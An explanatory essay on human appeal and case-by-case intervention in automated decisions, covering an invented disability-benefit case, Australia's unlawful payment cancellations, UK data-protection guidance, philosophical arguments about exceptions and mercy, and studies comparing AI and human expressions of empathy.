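# Human appeal and case-by-case intervention in automated decisions

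## Automated decisions and the points where a person can step in

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or shapes enough to affect the outcome. Benefits agencies use software to stop payments, lenders to refuse credit, employers to sift applicants, health insurers to turn down treatment, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A common safeguard is to let a human step in, either before the decision takes effect or afterwards on appeal, when the affected person asks the organisation to reconsider it. The reviewer is the person who examines the individual case and has the power to change its outcome. An override occurs when a reviewer departs from what the system decided or recommended.

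The simplest software applies a fixed rule, such as stopping a claimant's payment if they miss an appointment and give no reason within a week. Other programs compare a person's record with the records of many earlier people and produce a statistical score, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will default, and the lender refuses everyone on the wrong side of a cut-off. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of an insurer that scans drivers' social media posts, classes each driver as safe or unsafe, and sets the premium from the resulting score. The role of language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, tends to be less visible. For example, a caseworker asks one to summarise a long medical file, the summary leaves out a hospital stay, and the caseworker signs a refusal largely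 because of that omission.

Rule-based and scoring systems also go wrong in different ways. A faulty rule causes the same mistake in every case it affects, so one correction can fix them all. A score is a prediction, and as the ICO points out, predictions always carry a margin of error, so some people will fall on the wrong side of the cut-off even when the program works as intended.

(The regulator has since changed its name. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (2026), in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, announced that a new body took over the functions of the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO, on 30 September 2026, with the same powers.)

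Most automated decisions matter little. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening. Decisions become critical when the harm is large and hard to undo and the person has little choice about taking part. Someone who dislikes one lender's methods can try another, but there is usually only one benefits agency. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that Australia's main unemployment payment generally ran from about A$715 to A$837 a fortnight, against an estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult. A household in that position has no reserve to live on while an office corrects its mistake. The ICO adds that people in precarious finances and people with certain disabilities may be less able to understand or challenge a decision, so errors may do the most harm where fewer people can contest them.

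### An invented case

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A woman receives a disability benefit, and the agency requires her to attend a reassessment interview on 3 March. On 1 March an ambulance takes her to hospital with pneumonia, and she stays for twelve days. The interviewer's office records "did not attend". The next day the agency's system sends a letter asking for an explanation within seven days to her home, where nobody is there to open it. On 11 March the system classes her as not cooperating, stops the benefit and sends a second letter. She finds both letters when she gets home on 13 March.

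She missed the interview and did not answer the letter, so every entry in her file is true. The conclusion is still false, and the fact that would overturn it is in hospital records that the agency's software does not check. Advice to attend next time would offer her recourse, meaning something she can change about herself to get a better decision in future, but it would be useless to her.

In Australia, job seekers on income support must meet requirements such as attending appointments, under a scheme called the Targeted Compliance Framework. Until April 2022, an official who found that someone had persistently failed to meet them without a reasonable excuse had to reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that the official would also have to consider whether a penalty suited the circumstances. The explanatory papers gave the example of someone who misses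 a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

Nobody changed the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials went on deciding only whether there was a reasonable excuse, and that the system cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without one. The Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), put the total at 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people, each of whom lost four weeks of income. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of the scheme's users over much of the same period. The episode counts against the view that a human being is a sufficient safeguard, because an official took part in these cases but the process had no step for deciding whether the payment should be cancelled.

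### Where a person could act

If an officer must approve the stop on 11 March before it takes effect, the invented claimant can be spared the loss entirely. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* describes checkpoints of this kind, which an organisation can set to trigger on high risk, a sensitive context or low confidence in the system's output. But the officer sees the same file as the software, which records a missed interview and no reply. An officer who only reads the file will approve the stop, while one who telephones around will probably find her in hospital. Approval therefore corrects errors that show in the record and any others the officer has time to look for, but finding that time is difficult. The Alan Turing Institute lists bottlenecks, delay and tired reviewers among the limits of such checkpoints, along with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's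 output without checking it enough.

Review on appeal lets the claimant supply what she knows is missing from her file. She sends her discharge letter, and the reviewer reads it and overturns the conclusion that she failed to cooperate. A process's contestability is how far it lets her show that the decision was wrong and get it changed. The weakness of appeal is that it happens after her benefit has stopped. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), an organisation has up to a month to act on such a request and may take two more if the request is complex, which is a long time to go without a benefit. Appeal also helps only those who make one. If another patient missed her interview and is too ill to write, the reviewer never learns of her case.

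Now suppose the agency's rule does accept a hospital stay as an excuse, but only if the claimant reports it within seven days. If she reports it later, she still loses her income, even though the facts are right and the officer has applied the rule correctly. She needs an exception, which is a decision not to apply a rule to a case that it covers but fits badly. Exceptions rest on the idea of individual justice, that each case should be judged on its own merits and not only as a member of a group. They require a reviewer with the legal power to depart from the rule and software that can record the departure. Australian officials had that power from April 2022, but their software had nowhere to record its use. An exception doesn't change the rule, so the next claimant who reports a hospital stay late will also need a reviewer willing to make one.

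If the agency refuses, she can go to an outside appeal body, such as a tribunal. Its members do not work for the agency and can rule that it has misread the law, whereas an internal reviewer would normally follow the agency's reading. Outside appeals are slow, however. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes the case of Mr R. The authorities granted his unemployment payment on 21 July 2025 and cancelled it two days later because he had not entered into a job plan in time. The tribunal decided his case on 16 July 2026, almost a year after the cancellation.

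Finally, someone in charge can suspend the whole system. This is the fastest step in the sequence for protecting people who would never have appealed. The head of the Australian employment department paused the unlawful cancellations on 4 July 2024, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that 45 more people lost payments automatically under a neighbouring provision that the department did not pause until September.

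A pause does not compensate people it came too late to help. By 1 December 2025, the agencies had repaid 604 of the 964 people about A$873,000 in total, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. A pause also stops correct decisions along with wrong ones until the system is repaired, which in this case has taken years. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the employment department, DEWR, promised that human decision-makers would consider matters such as the risk of homelessness or family violence before any cut. In August 2026 the department's secretary, Duggan, set out a staged restart in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. Some cancellations resumed in October despite objections from welfare groups, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards*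 (2026). Cancellations for persistent failures, the kind that began the affair, remain paused, and Duggan expects them to resume in the first quarter of 2027.

### Involvement before, intervention after

UK data protection law distinguishes human involvement from human intervention, and the ICO warns organisations not to confuse them. Human involvement is a person's part in making the decision before it takes effect, as when the officer approves the stop. Human intervention happens afterwards, when the person affected asks for someone to review the decision, as the reviewer does in hearing the appeal.

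The right to intervention applies only to solely automated decisions with significant effects, and a decision is solely automated when no human takes a meaningful part in it. If the officer's approval on 11 March was meaningful, the claimant does not have this right, though other law may entitle her to a human review.

Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person's involvement counts only if they review the decision while it can still be changed, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind the decision. Building the system or typing in the data does not count, but a manager's check of the clocking-in records before warning an employee about lateness does. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) lists the guidance as a draft still under consultation, so details may change.

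Organisations can also look for human involvement at the wrong step. In the invented case, an officer might sign the final stop, but the damaging step, the classification as uncooperative, happened automatically days earlier. The ICO cautions that an organisation that misidentifies the decision will easily misjudge whether anyone was meaningfully involved in it.

Spot checks fall short on both human involvement and human intervention. If a manager at the agency carefully reviews one stopped claim in fifty, the other forty-nine have had no human involvement at all. Even the reviewed claim has had no human intervention, because the ICO describes intervention as a right that the person actively exercises after learning about the decision, and the claimant did not start the check. It matters who starts it because the manager works from the agency's own file, which in this case contains no mistake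 to find, while the claimant's request arrives with the discharge letter. Spot checks may still be a good way to discover that a rule produces wrong decisions in general, but they are a poor substitute for hearing from the person whose claim was wrongly stopped.

### What the person is there to do

So far the human has appeared mainly as someone who catches errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that catching errors is only one of several reasons to involve a person, and that lawmakers rarely specify which reason they have in mind. They define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single decision made together with an algorithm, and they deliberately do not require that the individual be any good at it. Of the nine roles they list, four bear most directly on appeals.

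The first is correction, which they divide into plain error, bias, and the case where a generally sound output does not suit the circumstances. For the last, they imagine a program that rates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. Their example of plain error is MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment agency used to look for benefit fraud. MIDAS sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, treated silence much as the invented agency does, and then took money from wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% were wrong, which is still a bad result. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not cleanly measure what reviewers added.

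A human may also be there to give reasons. Someone who has lost an income needs to know why before she can decide whether to contest the decision, and some systems cannot give her a satisfactory explanation. Another purpose may be to protect dignity. One version of this argument holds that a decision by a machine turns a person into an object, and that human attention is itself a form of respect. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version easier to accept, in which the human protects dignity by doing something useful, such as hearing the claimant's side. The human may also be there to take responsibility for the result. However, an organisation can use this role to blame an employee who had no real power over the outcome, whom the literature calls a "liability sponge".

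The remaining roles include serving as a backup for when the system breaks down, slowing the system, and preserving someone's job. In what they call the "stand-in" role, which they suspect is common, the person's presence mainly proves that somebody did something about automation.

Each role needs different powers. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains must understand how the system reached it, but need not be able to alter it. A liability sponge needs only to be present. If the agency gives the invented claimant a courteous officer who listens and explains the seven-day rule accurately but has no authority to restart the payment, it has arguably met her need for reasons, and perhaps for dignity, but she still cannot pay the rent. Another agency might restore the money promptly without explaining why. Only the second agency's work would count as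 a success under the reversal rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change wholly or partly in the appellant's favour.

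## The argument that people supply empathy and context

The usual argument for bringing a person into an automated decision is that people, unlike machines, have empathy and understand context. This argument combines four claims that are easy to confuse, and the invented claimant could make any of them.

Someone who missed an agency interview on 3 March could tell the reviewer that she was in hospital, a fact missing from her file. She could object that a seven-day limit for reporting a hospital stay makes no sense for someone too ill to write. If she was well but skipped the interview because she couldn't be bothered, she could still ask the officer for mercy because her brother has since died. Finally, she could say that whatever the agency decides, it owes her a hearing from someone who can understand her position.

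Researchers can measure whether people catch missing facts and rules that fit a case badly more often than software does. Those measurements can't establish whether an agency owes a person a hearing, because the person could ask for one even if the software never made a mistake.

### A fact that the data leave out

Software decides using facts that its designers chose in advance, but the right decision sometimes depends on a fact they did not include. A person can learn that fact and consider how it should affect the decision. Proponents therefore argue that a person should be able to review the case and override the software.

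The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight. An observer who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, however good its record, because broken legs are too rare for the formula to account for them.

Much of Meehl's book argues for formulas. His broken-leg example works because anyone can check that a leg is broken, and because a broken leg more or less settles whether someone goes out. Few of the things that tempt people to override a score meet both conditions. An officer's feeling that a claimant sounded sincere is hard to check and proves little about where she was on 3 March. Officers who override the formula whenever they have such a feeling may well make more mistakes than the formula would.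 The hypothetical claimant's hospital stay meets both conditions, since a discharge letter proves it and it fully explains her absence.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, explain why such facts are so often missing. Designers have to reduce information to a form that a program can process, and whatever is hard to count tends to be left out. They quote Solove's earlier work, which says that databases "capture the brute facts of what we do without the reasons". The entry "did not attend" records the claimant's absence but not the reason for it. A complete log of her missed appointments and unanswered letters, still without the reasons, would only make her look worse.

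The agency could instead look for better data, for example by linking its software to hospital admissions, so that her excuse would show up without anyone's help. But those records would not show the excuse of a claimant who spent the day in a police cell, or at the bedside of a parent in another town. Adding facts can also reduce the evidence behind each prediction. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, discuss a medical program that makes predictions about a patient by finding similar earlier patients. If its designers add the patient's height and weight for every year of life, fewer earlier patients will match.

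Claimants need a way to introduce facts that nobody planned for. Cen and Raghavan wrote in 2022 that people have a clear advantage here, because a judge can consider that a defendant volunteers or has dependants, while most data-driven rules, if not all, accept only a fixed set of inputs. Language models have since weakened this contrast, because they can read a discharge letter that no designer anticipated. Whether they give the letter the right weight is an empirical question. The possibility of missing facts is therefore a strong reason to let claimants submit new evidence, but it is a reason to have a person read that evidence only as long as people handle it better than models do.

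### A rule that fits the case badly

Any rule will occasionally defeat its own purpose, even when nobody disputes the facts, because lawmakers write rules for typical cases and cannot foresee every variation. Someone who understands the purpose can recognise such a case. On this view, the process needs a person with the power to make exceptions.

Aristotle described the problem in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws are written in general terms, he said, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case. He attributed this to the variety of human affairs, not to a fault in the law or the lawmaker. His remedy was *epieikeia*, usually translated as equity, which means correcting the law in such cases according to what the lawmaker would have said if present. He compared it to the soft lead rulers that builders used on the island of Lesbos, which bent to follow the shape of a stone.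 An exception for the hospital patient would therefore carry out the lawmaker's intention. The seven-day limit was presumably meant to stop people from inventing excuses months later, and excusing a patient who was on a ward for all seven days would not undermine that aim.

Statistical scores produce exceptions too. Cen and Raghavan point out that developers usually train a model to keep its average error small and then judge it by its accuracy, which is another average. A model that does well on average can still be badly wrong about a particular person. She may be an exception because the training data contain few people like her, because the model is too simple for the pattern, like a straight line drawn through a curve, or because the model was trained in one country for use in another. And since many employers can use the same hiring program, a single mistake may get one applicant rejected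 from job after job, whereas human recruiters at least make different mistakes.

Cen and Raghavan conclude that people have a right to be an exception. A decision-maker must not presume that a rule suits the person being judged, and may inflict harm only when sufficiently confident that the person is not an exception. Whether that confidence is sufficient depends on individualisation, uncertainty and harm. Individualisation is the extent to which the decision takes in relevant information about the person. Uncertainty is the doubt that remains, which more information could reduce but not eliminate, because the future is partly open. The worse the possible harm, the more confident the decision-maker has to be.

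The agency fails this test in the invented case. Stopping a disability benefit does serious harm, so the agency needed strong grounds for doing it. She may have left the letter unanswered because she refused to cooperate, but she could equally have been away or ill, and a few telephone calls could have removed much of the doubt. Because the agency took too little care before acting, it would have violated her right even if she had turned out to be uncooperative. This matters for contestability because people cannot always prove that a decision was mistaken. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a judge who refuses a defendant bail for fear that he will not return for trial. Once in jail, the defendant can never prove that he would have returned, but he may still be able to show that the judge had no adequate grounds for confidence.

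The duty of care that Cen and Raghavan describe doesn't require a human being. It applies equally to a machine and to a person using one, and software that refused to stop a benefit whenever the evidence was ambiguous might fulfil it well. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues instead that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, which he understands strictly, as ruling out any comparison with earlier cases or generalisation from them. His argument depends heavily on that definition. A model that learns from past cases generalises by design, so it can't meet the standard. But an officer with twenty years' experience generalises too, and it isn't obvious that anyone could recognise an unusual case without some idea of the usual ones.

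Binns also warns that human judgment can conflict with consistency and that organisations may apply it unevenly, giving some people individual attention and deciding other people's cases by score. If an agency's officers looked closely only at well-written appeals, for example, only people who write well would get individual justice. Solove and Matsumi worry less about inconsistency. They argue that in college admissions, selectors reasonably want some consistency along with "some swerves for special cases", and that a bias that varies from one selector to the next does less damage than one that software applies to everybody.

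A better rule would remove some of the need for exceptions. If the agency counted the seven days from a patient's discharge, it would help every future patient, including those who would never have asked for an exception. By Aristotle's reasoning, the new rule would still need exceptions, though perhaps fewer, so a person or software will always have to decide when to grant them. Whether a person should decide depends on how often people grant exceptions in the right cases and whether software could do better.

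### The case for a better machine instead

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error emerged only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, begins with Taylor's case but argues against a general right to have a person review a machine's decision. He considers four possible grounds for the right and rejects each.

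Huq argues partly from accuracy across the population. Where people and software can both do a task, he says, software will often make fewer errors, and human overrides tend to make the results worse. His examples include Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city abandoned it and returned to human judgment, and the rate of successful finds fell sharply.

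Another argument for human appeal is that the person affected may want to take part in the decision and offer reasons. Taylor had information that the system lacked. Huq accepts this, but he thinks it matters more whether the system was flawed than whether it erred in her case. By requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people. If the records behind the background check were bad, the agency should correct them for everyone, and fixing one case at a time may delay that. He adds that appeals introduce their own errors.

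Huq also doubts that new reasons can make much difference where a decision legally depends only on a fixed list of facts. A driver who breaks a numerical speed limit gains little by explaining that the road was empty, though the explanation might help under a law that required reasonable driving. This is a good objection to the idea that being human in itself gives a reviewer the power to act on such reasons. The Australian officials, for example, had discretion over penalties only because Parliament had given it to them.

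Another argument is that when the state acts against people, it owes them reasons and individual attention. Huq replies that the state often gives no reasons. The US Supreme Court, for instance, usually does not explain why it declines to hear a case. He accepts that some evidence is about a particular person in a way that statistics are not, and illustrates the difference with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, infers that the screen is blue now. A friend walks past, looks at the screen and believes it is blue. If it was another colour, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend has reason to doubt her eyesight, because her belief was supposed to depend on what the screen showed.

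Huq thinks the owner's kind of evidence is good enough for predictions, such as whether a prisoner on parole will reoffend. It works badly for assigning blame, since a penalty that does not depend on what people did gives them no reason to behave. But deterrence, he says, is the state's interest, not the individual's. An example in *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes 2022) suggests that the individual also has an interest at stake. You bought a ticket to a concert, but 99 per cent of the audience got in without one, and the authorities prosecute you on the basis of that figure. The prosecution makes your choice to pay meaningless and punishes you for what strangers did. You have an obvious interest in avoiding that, whatever the effect on future audiences.

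The invented agency makes a similar error if it assumes that a silent claimant is refusing to cooperate because most silent claimants are. It is judging her past conduct, so it needs evidence about her in particular. But even Geddes's example calls only for individual evidence, which a machine can collect by scanning tickets at the concert gate.

The remaining argument for human review is its effect on society. Review slows the state down, which Huq thinks might be desirable for armed drones. It can also counter excessive trust in machines and leave room for the law to develop. He doubts that these benefits justify an individual right. Regular audits, for instance, could guard against excessive trust without depending on who happens to appeal.

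Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human decision. Statisticians call a forecast calibrated when, for example, it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Huq uses the term more broadly. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details to later work. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese reviews the article and describes its aim more simply as a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. He expects that people may eventually demand machine decisions where those are better.

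Both proposals improve the claimant's odds, which may help most people more than a right to appeal would. But if a system wrongly stops one benefit in ten thousand, its low error rate doesn't help the person who loses that benefit. Huq accepts this, comparing it to the errors of criminal trials, but criminal courts also let people appeal. Cen and Raghavan's argument applies here because the right they discuss concerns the particular person whom an average, such as a standard of performance, does not describe.

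Huq also narrows the disagreement by saying that machines are not suited to decisions with an ethical or other normative element, and will not be for the foreseeable future. Solove and Matsumi quote him on this point with approval. They argue that the length of a sentence cannot be correct or incorrect in the way a guilty verdict can. Software may predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but someone still has to decide how much the prediction should count. Huq lists welfare decisions among those that machines can plausibly make, but many of them depend on terms such as "reasonable excuse", which require a value judgment as well as a finding of fact. The two sides therefore disagree in large part about how many public decisions are pure predictions.

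### Mercy

Now suppose the facts are right, the rule fits and the claimant deserves the penalty. She skipped the interview out of laziness, but her brother has since died. The argument for a human reviewer is that a decent system sometimes spares people a penalty they deserve. No rule can specify when, because anyone who meets a rule's terms is entitled to the result, and mercy is not an entitlement. If software can only apply rules, whether written by hand or learned from earlier decisions, then only a person can show mercy.

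*Mercy in Context* (Gray, 2024) adapts a story from the philosopher Antony Duff. Fred discovers that George, his old friend and business partner, has been embezzling from the firm. When Fred goes to George's house to confront him, he finds George in tears because his husband has just died in an accident. Duff thinks it would be grotesque for Fred to brush this aside and shout about the money, and that there is a strong case for dropping the matter. If George were on trial for embezzlement, his loss would be legally irrelevant, and he could only beg for mercy.

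Fred can forgive the theft partly because the money was his. A benefits officer who waives a penalty gives up something that belongs to the public, and many philosophers and lawyers object to mercy for reasons like this. Gray describes a convicted murderer who once won a medal for bravery. The law requires fifty years in prison, but her lawyer asks for a shorter sentence because of the medal. Dan Markel, a critic of mercy, would say that a shorter sentence treats other offenders unequally and overrides what voters decided. Martha Nussbaum, a defender, would answer that the law is flawed because it doesn't take the rest of a person's life into account. More data will not settle their dispute because, as Gray observes, the two sides usually agree about the facts and about what the law requires.

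Nussbaum compares mercy to Aristotle's *epieikeia* (equity), so the boundary between mercy and equity is open to argument. One practical test is whether the lawmakers would have made the exception if someone had described the case to them. They very likely would have for the hospital patient, but probably not for the murderer with the medal, since sentencing rules leave out military service and it is easy to foresee that some murderers will have good war records.

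In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) hold that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. According to the summary in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez made a weaker claim in a later lecture, that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice. The stronger claim is partly plausible. If an agency programmed its system to cancel one penalty in ten at random, that would be a lottery. If the system cancelled the penalty of everyone who had lost a close relative, bereaved claimants would be entitled to cancellation and would not need mercy. But the same reasoning applies to human officers once their managers issue guidance on when to be lenient. A language model might also recommend leniency in a case that no guidance mentions. Whether that would count as mercy depends on whether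 mercy requires someone who feels for the other person, and comparing outcomes cannot settle that question.

Huq objects that mercy is a poor foundation for any right, because by definition nobody has a right to mercy. He adds that mercy has become rare even in criminal courts, where it fits most naturally, and sees no reason to begin reviving it with automated decisions. His objection succeeds against a right to receive mercy, but it leaves open whether an agency should have someone with the power to grant it. Many countries, for example, let prisoners petition for a pardon without promising one.

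The psychologist Paul Bloom raises a harder objection in *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares empathy to a spotlight, which illuminates the person it falls on and leaves everyone else in the dark. People feel most for those who are close to them, attractive or similar to themselves. He cites an experiment in which Daniel Batson and colleagues told participants about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. Participants who had tried to imagine her feelings were more willing to move her ahead of children with a stronger claim. A reviewer is in much the same position, because the appellant can describe her grief in person and the claimants who did not appeal appear only as numbers. Huq similarly argues that giving officials more room for empathy also gives them more room for biased reasoning, and that programmes such as Britain's National Health Service did more for people in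 need than individual sympathy could.

Bloom objects to sharing another person's feelings, not to caring about their welfare, and he distinguishes shared feeling from the ability to understand what someone else is thinking. A reviewer can work out why a frightened patient ignored her post without feeling frightened too. So his objection counts mainly against mercy that depends on the reviewer being moved, and much less against the idea that a reviewer should understand the claimant's position.

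### A hearing from someone who could be in her place

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's view of mercy rests on role-reversibility, an idea they had proposed four years earlier in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019). It holds that those who judge should themselves be open to the same kind of judgment, so that the people on either side of a decision could in principle change places. The argument starts from democratic equality, which they take to mean that citizens rule themselves. A decision is self-rule only if whoever makes it also lives under such decisions. A machine does not, since it cannot go to prison or lose its income. They conclude that some decisions should stay with people.

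They designed the argument to hold even as technology improves. They write that it is plausible today to defend human judgment because people catch errors that machines miss, but that this defense "will wear thin as technology evolves". Role-reversibility would still apply if machines produced better results in every respect. Their central example is the criminal jury, whose members may reflect that they could have been the ones on trial.

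The idea fits some human decision-makers better than others. Jurors are ordinary citizens who could face trial themselves, but a judge is unlikely to be tried for burglary. A benefits officer could fall ill and need the benefit one day, though a secure salary makes that unlikely. If exposure to the same kind of decision is what matters, a panel that included former claimants would satisfy the principle better than a senior manager would, and simply having a human decide would not be enough.

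Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends. The ideal may be necessary to secure those ends when judges are human, but something else might secure them when judges are AIs. If, for example, the point of having judges who could be defendants is to discourage cruelty, a legal limit on penalties might discourage it whether the judge is a human or an AI. If this reply is accepted, the claim to a hearing depends on another empirical question, which is what arrangement best achieves the end. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson resist this reply by treating reversibility as part of what makes a judgment legitimate, whatever else it achieves.

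Huq also challenges the interest in being heard. American law gives defendants a right to choose their own lawyer, but a defendant who uses it takes part through someone else, so Huq doubts the law much values personal participation for its own sake. He does not think human attention reliably respects people's dignity either. An overworked official who assesses a claimant in a few minutes may humiliate her, and she has to reveal her failings to a powerful stranger. Users of Woebot, an automated therapy program, have said they find it easier to talk to than a person because they do not feel judged. Huq suspects that the wish for a human listener may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" for now, and that it may fade as people get used to machines.

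Coglianese cites evidence from eBay, which gives buyers and sellers a fully automated way to resolve disputes. Customers who have used it are apparently more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. That is impressive, but unlike the claimant, an eBay customer who dislikes the process can shop elsewhere.

If the purpose of a hearing is to make people feel respected, or more willing to comply, then this kind of evidence is relevant and a machine might one day serve equally well. Huq mentions research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler that links a chance to be heard by an official with greater compliance afterwards, and notes that other researchers have recently challenged it. In its strict form, the claim is that the state may take away someone's income only through a process in which she can address a fellow citizen who answers for the result, regardless of how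 the process makes her feel. In a footnote, Huq concedes that he may have no complete response to the view that the state's legitimacy depends on personal participation, and says only that he does not find it compelling. Better software would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what citizens owe one another.

Under the strict form, a sympathetic listener is not enough, because Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's principle concerns whoever makes the judgment. If an agency employee took the claimant's call and typed her account into a program that decided the appeal, she would have spoken to a person who could be in her place, but that person would not have judged her case.

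## Evidence on empathy and context in machines and people

The argument for a human reviewer depends on the assumption that machines lack empathy and a grasp of context, and that people have both. Many people agree at least that machines lack empathy. Researchers interviewed 36 kidney-transplant patients and supporters for *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, and 26 of them presumed that only humans have empathy.

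Whether they were right depends on which ability they meant. Expressing empathy means producing words that a person in trouble finds kind and understanding. Feeling empathy means sharing that person's distress or caring about it. Someone who appeals a decision also needs the decision-maker to let her circumstances affect the outcome when they should and to disregard them otherwise. A person or a machine can have one of these abilities without the others.

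### Writing a compassionate reply

Language models express empathy well, at least in short written replies. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 participants in all. They prepared ten first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, collected replies from people and from OpenAI's GPT-4, and asked participants to rate the compassion in each reply on a five-point scale. The human writers in the first experiment were the best five of ten volunteers, as ranked by the research team. Participants did not know who had written what. They gave GPT-4's replies 4.08 on average and the human replies 3.50, a Cohen's d of 0.73. (Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.)

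For the third experiment, the team recruited trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line, and GPT-4 still scored higher. The gap was 0.83 points when participants did not know the source and 0.38 when they did. It was larger for bad experiences than for good ones, and people who write to an appeals office are usually describing bad ones. GPT-4 seems to have scored higher partly because its replies were more thorough. They summarised what the person had said, asked for more detail and acknowledged the person's feelings more often than the volunteers' did.

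However, the crisis volunteers normally work by telephone, and the raters were onlookers. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) addressed the second problem by asking 148 people to describe six experiences of their own. The participants chose whether a stranger or GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, should answer each one, and most of them returned later to rate replies written for them. They rated GPT-4o's replies about a quarter of a point higher than the human replies on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for making them feel heard.

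In three other studies, Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine themselves in a situation. GPT-4o's lead depended heavily on which human replies it was compared with. It led by more than 0.8 points when undergraduate assistants had written the replies, but by about 0.2 when the researchers used the hand-picked ones from the earlier experiments. A benefits agency must staff its appeals office with ordinary, hurried employees, so the larger gap may be more relevant.

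Models can also recognise empathy in people's writing. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) reports that three language models judged it almost as well as experts in empathic communication and much better than lay people.

Yet participants in all four of Wenger and colleagues' studies tended to choose the human, doing so between 57% and 62% of the time. Indifference would produce 50%, so the preference was mild. In two of the studies, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time.

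### The effect of the label

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, on how much it matters who people think wrote a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive. Participants who suspected, without being prompted, that the supposed human had used AI gave lower ratings.

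In the first of the nine studies, the human label had an effect of d = 0.34. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with 272 participants and a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.47. Zhao also measured three aspects of empathy separately. The human label clearly raised ratings for sharing the participant's feelings and for caring, but the difference for understanding was smaller and could have been due to chance. Rubin and colleagues likewise traced the effect mainly to replies that stressed shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because a reader can judge from the text alone whether the writer has understood her, but she won't believe the writer cares unless she believes the writer is someone who can care.

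The wording of AI responses therefore raises their empathy ratings while the AI label lowers them, and which effect is larger varies. In the comparison with crisis volunteers, the label roughly halved GPT-4's lead. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine wrote the text* describes a study in which readers rated human therapy transcripts above artificial ones once they learned the true sources. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of the research, also finds that wording and label have opposite effects and that people prefer human empathy.

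An agency might conclude that it should have a model draft its letters and an officer sign them. Going by these results, claimants would like the letters until they began to suspect that a model had written them. *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, published by Neuroscience News, reports that participants in Rubin and colleagues' research were willing to wait days or even weeks for a human reply when a chatbot would have answered at once. Those participants were waiting for comfort, though, and a claimant waiting for rent money may choose differently.

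### Whether anyone feels anything

Wenger and colleagues hold that AI has no emotional experience and so cannot share another person's experience or be truly concerned. They assume this in their experiments and do not test it. Ratings of a text can't show whether its author felt anything, whether the author is a person or an AI.

People can feel empathy but often don't. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite research showing that people avoid empathy because it takes effort, and that health workers hold some back to protect themselves from burnout. A reviewer on her fortieth appeal of the day may well have no empathy left for the person appealing.

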